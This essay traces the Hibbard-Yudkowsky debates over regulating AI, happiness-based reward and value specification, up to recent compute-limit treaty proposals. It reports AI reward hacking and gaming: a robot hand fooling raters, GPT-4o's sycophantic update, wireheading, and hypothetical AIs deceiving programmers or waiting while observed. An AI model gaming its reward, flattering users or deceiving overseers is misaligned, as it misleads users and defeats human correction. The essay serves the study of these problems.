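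Hibbard considered whether to prohibit AI, leave it unregulated or regulate it, and arrived at regulation by ruling out the other two. The computer scientist Bill Joy had advocated prohibition in Wired in 2000, but Hibbard thought it was impossible, because people would want the wealth and leisure that AI could bring, and preventing outlaw projects would mean stopping technological progress worldwide. SIAI and most SL4 members preferred to leave AI unregulated, but he expected voters to reject that once machines began to frighten them.

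Critics had objected that regulation would slow responsible projects and let reckless ones win. Hibbard answered that illegal projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project might have a budget on the scale of national defense, then about $400 billion a year. He had no good answer for countries that refused to regulate, and hoped that democracies would build a safe AI first.

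Takeoff speed explains only part of the dispute. It matters a great deal for rules that governments adopt after seeing a warning. But a limit on computing power that is already in force does not require governments to react in time, and it might prevent a hard takeoff as well as a soft one.

### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Three days later Hibbard posted a draft, warning that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement.

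Hibbard's rule covered any machine that could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning its responses to inputs changed over time. He guessed that *N* might be 10¹⁵. The rule required these machines to have human happiness as their only initial reinforcement value. Harmless learning programs that needed more than *N* operations per second could apply for an exemption.

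He described a strict and a milder way to enforce the rule:

- Under the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. Chips with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N* would contain a mechanism that detected when they were working together in a large cluster, and would shut down without an inspection certificate. The police would also cultivate informers.
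- Under the milder version, private projects could get licences. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

Treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

In 2003, 10¹⁵ operations per second was 25 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, the kind of installation where Hibbard expected AI to appear first. A single chip now runs at about that speed. A comment on a post by MIRI equates 10²⁰ operations with 27 hours on an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, which works out to about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

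Hibbard's limit was a rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The European Union's AI Act instead uses the total number of operations in training, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if that total exceeds 10²⁵. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would perform about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so it would take more than 300 years to reach the European threshold.

Yudkowsky immediately objected that an AI could satisfy the rule without making anyone happy. In a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply, he also wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". He added that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence, and that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives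 or SIAI. Hibbard later accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process".

Yudkowsky's objection is serious, because a law that requires a dangerous value makes matters worse. But the objection applies to only half of the draft, since a government could limit and inspect computing power without specifying what an AI should value. Yudkowsky's jibe about prohibiting Hibbard's design was also, in a sense, a proposal for a specific regulation.

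### Collective volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky replaced CFAI's definition of Friendliness with "collective volition", which he soon renamed "coherent extrapolated volition". His example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. An AI would similarly work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. It would give more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak or confused ones, and would act where people's wishes agreed. The programmers would supply only a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then rewrite or abolish. If those wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to stop safely.

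Yudkowsky also hoped this would leave people with less to fight over. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist who was building a superintelligence and wanted to avoid ruining the future. They could not tell him to obey the Qur'an, because he would refuse. They might tell him to distrust his present opinions and consult a wiser version of all humanity, and by the same reasoning they should do so themselves. This argument works for people who already suspect they may be wrong, but it gives someone who just wants to rule the world no reason to cooperate.

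In December 2005, Hibbard called the new theory an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". He still thought it ignored politics. As he read it, SIAI's only plan was to build AI before anyone else, and he did not think SIAI could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he argued, the government would take over the project. As an example, he cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whose work on encryption the government had suppressed after Davida applied for a patent in 1977.

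Hibbard repeated that the theory gave the AI no values to learn by while it was developing. He doubted that humanity's wishes would converge, because any prediction covers many possible futures and people might want different things in each. He also objected to the idea of a "final" state of human history, because history had always been open-ended.

The objection to a final state is the weakest of these, since Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that people could change. He also planned for the AI to shut down if the procedure failed to converge. Hibbard had a better answer to that, which was that other groups could still build a superintelligence by other methods, and SIAI had no plan for stopping them. He raised the matter again in May 2006 in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), asking whether SIAI intended to take over the world before governments could react,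 and if not, how anyone but a government could enforce its design.

### SIAI gives up CFAI

By then Yudkowsky had abandoned the proposal that Hibbard first attacked. In June 2006 the two argued over whether Yudkowsky could fairly criticize a paper Hibbard had published in 2001. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not like it if someone quoted CFAI as an example of what not to do, but he conceded that it was a legitimate example and said he would ask only that the person make clear he "no longer" held its ideas. Six days later he added that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in CFAI that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. He stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

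He attributed the change to new approaches and higher standards, and did not credit Hibbard. The higher standards made the timing problem worse. On 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Shane Legg commented that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to build one before its competitors. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate module, and that working on it meant working on AI while ruling out the unstable designs. Legg answered that this left one small group with a harder problem and fewer methods than its many competitors.

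Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, pointed out that there was no sense in hurrying to build an AI that would do harm. That is a good reason for one group to be careful, but it does not slow down the others. Legg had come from the technical side to the same difficulty as Hibbard, which was that somebody would have to restrain the other groups unless the careful one was also the fastest.

### From no regulation to a treaty

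Hibbard still put politics first in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. They agreed that AI could be catastrophic but disagreed about why. Hibbard expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to be able to learn human values. He worried more about an AI that knew the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominated everyone else for their benefit. He considered the political problems harder than the technical ones, and thought it impossible to slow AI down.

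Muehlhauser was unsure which problems were harder, but he thought a slowdown might be possible. He suggested persuading leading researchers to hold back, or getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, although he feared this could start an arms race.

Yudkowsky has since come to favour government action much stricter than anything Hibbard proposed. In 2023 he called for a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its preamble warns that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people".

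That November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and ban dangerous research, while keeping current, safe applications available. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". The agreement would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit any above 10²⁴, a tenth of the European threshold.

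The agreement would also cover any cluster with the capacity of 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is 16 times Hibbard's limit for a whole machine. His limit for individual chips now looks far too low. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an ordinary PC can perform 10¹⁴ operations per second or more. Hibbard's strict version would have restricted chips at 10¹² or below.

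Yudkowsky's new position is closer to his old one than it appears. In 2003 he wrote that he knew of no guidelines that could make an AI project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. Officials would not need to recognize a Friendly design to enforce a ban on large training runs, but the ban would have to be worldwide, and Hibbard had dismissed a worldwide prohibition as impossible. His reasons still apply, because governments and companies want the benefits of AI and a country outside the agreement may go ahead.

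More efficient programs could also make a limit on hardware ineffective. A commenter on MIRI's proposed thresholds thought it possible that 10²⁰ operations, which a single chip could perform in 27 hours, would be enough to build a superintelligence. Nobody could realistically police every run of that size, though the proposed ban on research might delay the discovery of such an efficient program. Hibbard had listed the same danger among his "wild cards" in 2003, giving the example of Goertzel's Novamente reaching human-level intelligence at 10¹¹ operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed at which Hibbard's rule would have applied.

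## Can an AI take its values from human happiness? The dispute from 2001 to 2008

Hibbard complained that SIAI had not settled what an AI should value while it was still learning. He proposed rewarding the AI for making people happy. Yudkowsky thought this would be fatal, and they argued about it, with long breaks, from 2003 to 2008.

### Happiness as the reward

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, described the idea in a column for the magazine Computer Graphics. He rejected rules such as Asimov's laws because rules are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He proposed to control an AI through what it was rewarded for instead, in three steps:

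1. Train relatively simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its reward, so that human happiness reinforces its behavior and unhappiness discourages it.
3. Have this machine learn to predict future happiness, and use the predictions as values too.

Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness. If three people score 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, the average is 6, and killing the third person raises it to 8. He preferred the example of a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is most needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any values that serve its own interests.

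He chose faces and voices because he wanted values "grounded" in things a machine could sense, to avoid the loopholes he saw in SIAI's undefined terms. Goertzel, by contrast, had classed happiness as a Hard value, one that a young AI has no concept of.

### Drugs and mannequins

In May 2003, Hibbard's draft law for AI defined happiness in much the same way, as whatever a program trained by experts in human behavior recognized as happiness in people's expressions, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this definition with "euphoride", an imaginary pleasure drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would seem to work as long as it lacked the physical power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

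Hibbard answered Yudkowsky the next day that this described a simple reflex, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent mind, he argued, predicts the long-term effects of its actions. Its model of the world would connect happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and drug addiction with unhappiness. A baby at first loves its mother through simple values about warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and as it learns, those values become attached to a much richer picture of her. Hibbard wrote that he responded to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

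The baby's simple values grow into concern for a person, but this does not show that learning alone causes the change, because human babies have brains that evolved to form attachments. A machine built only to maximize a signal could use its richer model of the world to find better ways of producing the signal, perhaps by using a doll with a tape recording. Hibbard expected the change in "any truly intelligent AI" but did not explain what would cause it.

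### Learning from agreement

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard (2004) proposed two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. The other set learns how to act, and is rewarded according to the happiness that the first set recognizes. Hibbard thought this safer than a fixed definition because intelligent machines would change the world.

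He also suggested counting dead people at the lowest possible level of happiness. On a scale that starts at 0, killing the third person in the earlier example would then lower the average from 6 to 5.3.

He wanted the AI to give heavy weight to the long term so that it would not favor short-lived pleasures. Reinforcement learning usually sets this weight with a discount factor, γ, so that a reward tomorrow counts γ times as much as one today, a reward the day after counts γ² times as much, and so on. Suppose a drug adds 10 units of happiness today and takes away 1 on every later day. Its total value is 10 − γ/(1 − γ), which is negative when γ is above about 0.91, so an AI with a discount factor that high would not give people the drug.

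This does not help with a drug that never wears off. Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 contributor, objected in June 2006 that the AI could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not call this "long-term life satisfaction", and that the AI would share their judgement. Powell answered that he would not leave people's pleasure centers on because he cared about what people said they wanted, while Hibbard's AI cared only about making them happy.

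The 2004 design is also circular, because the AI is trained on the agreement of whoever it already recognizes as human. If it mistakes realistic dolls for humans, the approval it records from them helps decide what it counts as human next. Hibbard did not say what would stop such an error from growing.

### Tanks and smiley faces

In June 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. The draft quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure, in which an AI runs exactly as its programmers wrote it but does not do what they expected.

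The chapter compared the proposal to a well-known story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classified another 100 of their photos perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the story may be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. He asked whether a superintelligence that valued smiles as such a network might define them would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

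Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky on 5 June that he had never proposed a network like the Army's and that he had replaced the 2001 design. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than a person could, and smiley faces would not fool it. Two days later he told Yudkowsky that he repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he still wanted long-term human happiness as the reward. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) publicly accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

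Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old design and the new one. He kept the 2001 passage because it was a clear introduction and because, he said, it came from a peer-reviewed journal. The second reason was poor, since the article is a column by its own description, but whether it was peer-reviewed doesn't affect whether the design would work.

He also explained why the programmers might not catch the mistake in time. A young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that such faces do not count. Once it can make them, the enormous number of smiles it is producing will far outweigh its programmers' "frantic frowns".

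The published chapter (2008) kept the passage. In the footnotes, Yudkowsky added the warning about the tank story, reported Hibbard's view that it did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, and directed readers to both men's replies.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Yudkowsky gave his most careful version of the argument in an email on 12 June. In Dataset 1, the programmers label 15 examples for a young AI. In Dataset 2, the AI has become a superintelligence and meets 18 new cases without labels. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

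| Examples | "A smiling human" | "Anything with the shape of a smile" |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1: 3 human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Dataset 1: 12 animals, boats and cars | No | No |
| Dataset 2: 2 new human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Dataset 2: 13 animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | No | No |
| Dataset 2: 3 molecular smiley faces | No | Yes |

The labels in Dataset 1 cannot show which rule the AI has learned. Its programmers find out only when it meets a smiley face.

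Many different rules can fit the same set of examples. A three-by-three black-and-white image has nine pixels, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible images. A rule that sorts them into smiles and non-smiles must classify each one, so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules. Labelling 15 different images fixes 15 of those classifications and leaves 2⁴⁹⁷ rules that fit. Exactly half of these rules classify any given unlabelled image as a smile.

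A learner therefore needs an "inductive bias", a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. One reader of Yudkowsky's later post objected that his argument would prove that learning from examples never works, when it often does. The reader suggested choosing the simplest rule, but a preference for simplicity is itself a bias and may not lead to the rule that people want. Another reader did not see why "tank or no tank" was any simpler than "cloudy or sunny".

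The counting argument shows that more computing power cannot by itself make the AI choose the right rule, which was Yudkowsky's answer to the charge of contradiction. It does not show that the AI will choose the wrong one. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a human smile, since even a pixel-by-pixel comparison would do that, but he denied that it would have to put them in different classes.

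### Would it classify as people do, and would it care?

Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky on 15 June with a better argument. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not a particular algorithm. Evolution and science are both examples, because survival reinforces some mutations and experiments reinforce some theories. The failure of one kind of neural network therefore proves nothing about the whole approach. He also argued that people understand one another because they mostly agree about how to classify things, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He accepted that there would be borderline cases, but thought people were nearly unanimous about what counts as a human.

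This is a good reply to the dataset example. In the 2004 design, the AI keeps getting new labels, so people can correct it when it first encounters a smiley face, provided it still accepts their corrections. Hibbard's confidence about the word "human" is harder to accept. Luke Muehlhauser later asked him whether the word covered people with severe brain damage or minds copied into a computer, and there is no consensus on either.

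Yudkowsky had already raised a more serious problem on 12 June. An AI rewarded for agreement can manufacture signs of agreement, for example with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" The AI probably knows, as Hibbard would say, that these are not people agreeing, but this knowledge protects people only if the reward depends on it.

The problem is clearest in the 2001 plan, in which "relatively simple machines" would learn to recognize happiness and their results would become the superintelligence's reward. However well the superintelligence understood happiness, its reward would still depend on what those simpler machines had learned. In 2006, Hibbard defended an improved version of the plan, in which happiness would be recognized better than any human could recognize it.

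### "Magical Categories"

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories* (2008), posted that August on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that people underestimate how much they rely on their own values when they apply a simple word. In his view, Hibbard could see at once that a molecular smiley face was not a smile because he knew it was not what he wanted. But someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa was smiling, although the painting is no more alive than the smiley face.

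New technology also creates cases that old examples do not cover. Yudkowsky gave the example of Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI what to do about her, because nobody then had faced that question.

Even a perfect definition of a smile would not be enough. The AI could get smiles only by pleasing people while it was weak, but once it was strong enough, it would wire a human face into a permanent smile and start copying the face. One commenter added that an AI that foresaw this would gain very little from the smiles it got while weak, and that its main reason for behaving well would be to deceive its programmers.

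Shane Legg agreed in the comments that happy faces were too shallow a goal. But he thought intelligence required forming deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not fill the world with smiley faces by accident. The tank network had failed because it learned from a few photos that shared a flaw. A machine that had processed vast amounts of varied information would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, even though people cannot define these concepts well. Legg suspected that it would then not be very hard to open the machine's "brain", find the concepts and make them its goals.

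Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard's proposal would be worse if the AI could tell smiles from happiness, because it would still pursue smiles. He also doubted that there was one correct set of abstractions to find, since an apple can be classed as a red thing, a product of evolution or something to sell. Poisons form a natural group only because of what they do to the human body, and what people value similarly depends on the complicated workings of human morality. He argued that an AI trying to predict when people would say yes would learn to count drugs and persuasive but faulty arguments among the causes, and would have no reason to separate what is right from what people can be made to call right.

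Legg had the stronger argument about learning. To predict people well, an AI has to learn how they use moral words, and people often distinguish between real and manipulated consent. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about motivation, because finding such a concept inside an AI does not make the AI act on it. Legg's proposal for connecting the concept to the AI's motivation was a research program, and he only guessed that it would be easy.

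### Hibbard changes his mind about reward

By 2012, Hibbard had come to see a problem with reward itself. He told Muehlhauser that April, in their published debate, that standard reinforcement learning uses only rewards that come from the AI's environment, and that this was not a reasonable model of how real agents form their values. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had shown in 2011 that a reinforcement learner would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its observations to give itself the highest reward. Researchers call this "wireheading", after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains.

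Hibbard's solution was to define an AI's values in terms of its model of the world. The AI infers the state of the world from its observations, then scores that state. Tampering with a camera changes what the AI will see but does not make anyone better off, so an AI that predicts this gives the plan a low score. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compared this with his reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He could foresee that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cared about them now. This explains the example of his wife's voice much better than his 2003 email did. He noted that the method needs an accurate model of the world, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

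In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), Hibbard admitted that his AI would have modified people to make them easier to satisfy. He said the same of his 2004 and 2008 versions. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but called it "moot" now that he had identified the true error. His admission is close to Yudkowsky's 2003 objection about drugs and closer to Powell's 2006 objection. Model-based values alone do not remove the error, because an AI that alters people changes the real world, not just its view of it. The AI would also need to judge any change to people by what they valued beforehand, as Hibbard did when he considered addiction.

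SIAI welcomed his new work. Its paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cited him that year for the idea of an AI that values states of the world instead of reward. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings, Hibbard says that the institute gave him its 2012 prize for the best safety paper at a conference on general AI, and that he became one of its research associates in December.

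The idea of treating reward as evidence also returned in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). The paper proposed an AI that uses its reward signal to learn what it should value, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper with the signal. In 2001, CFAI had similarly treated programmers' statements about Friendliness as evidence.

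### Training on human ratings

AI companies now use a method that resembles Hibbard's 2004 design. Paul Christiano and colleagues described an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compare pairs of an AI's behaviors, a second program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and those predictions become the AI's reward. The researchers kept collecting comparisons as the AI improved, much as Hibbard wanted the recognition of happiness to keep developing. The main difference is that the raters judge the AI's behavior, while Hibbard wanted to measure how happy the AI made people.

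The method worked on tasks whose reward was hard to write down, but in one small case it trained a system to win the raters' approval without doing the task. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the raters as if it had grasped it.

A larger failure came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model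 did well in automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly "off".

Real people pressed the button and their approval was sincere, so the AI had not mistaken dolls for humans. But the ratings measured whether users liked an answer at that moment, whereas Hibbard had wanted to reward long-term satisfaction. The failure supports both Hibbard's warning about immediate pleasure and Yudkowsky's warning about signs of approval. OpenAI could also withdraw the model within days, which Yudkowsky did not expect to be possible with a superintelligence.

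Language models have reopened the argument about classification. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He thought this made human values easier to specify than Yudkowsky and MIRI had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that getting a concept into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that he had always been talking about preferences.

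*Magical Categories* gives each of them some support. Yudkowsky wrote there that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", which he described as conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". Language models have made that much easier than he expected. But his example of the AI that copies a smiling face assumes the AI has learned the category perfectly, so he was already worried about more than classification.

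The disagreement about preferences continues. In *Alignment Will Happen by Default. What's Next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued from the behavior of language models that developers are largely succeeding in making AIs that intend what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares argued the opposite that year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compared training to evolution, which favored ancestors who sought energy-rich food and left their descendants with a taste for sweetness that a calorie-free sweetener can satisfy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. Good behavior so far is evidence for Garriga-Alonso's view, but it is weaker evidence if an AI knows it is being observed and could gain by waiting.
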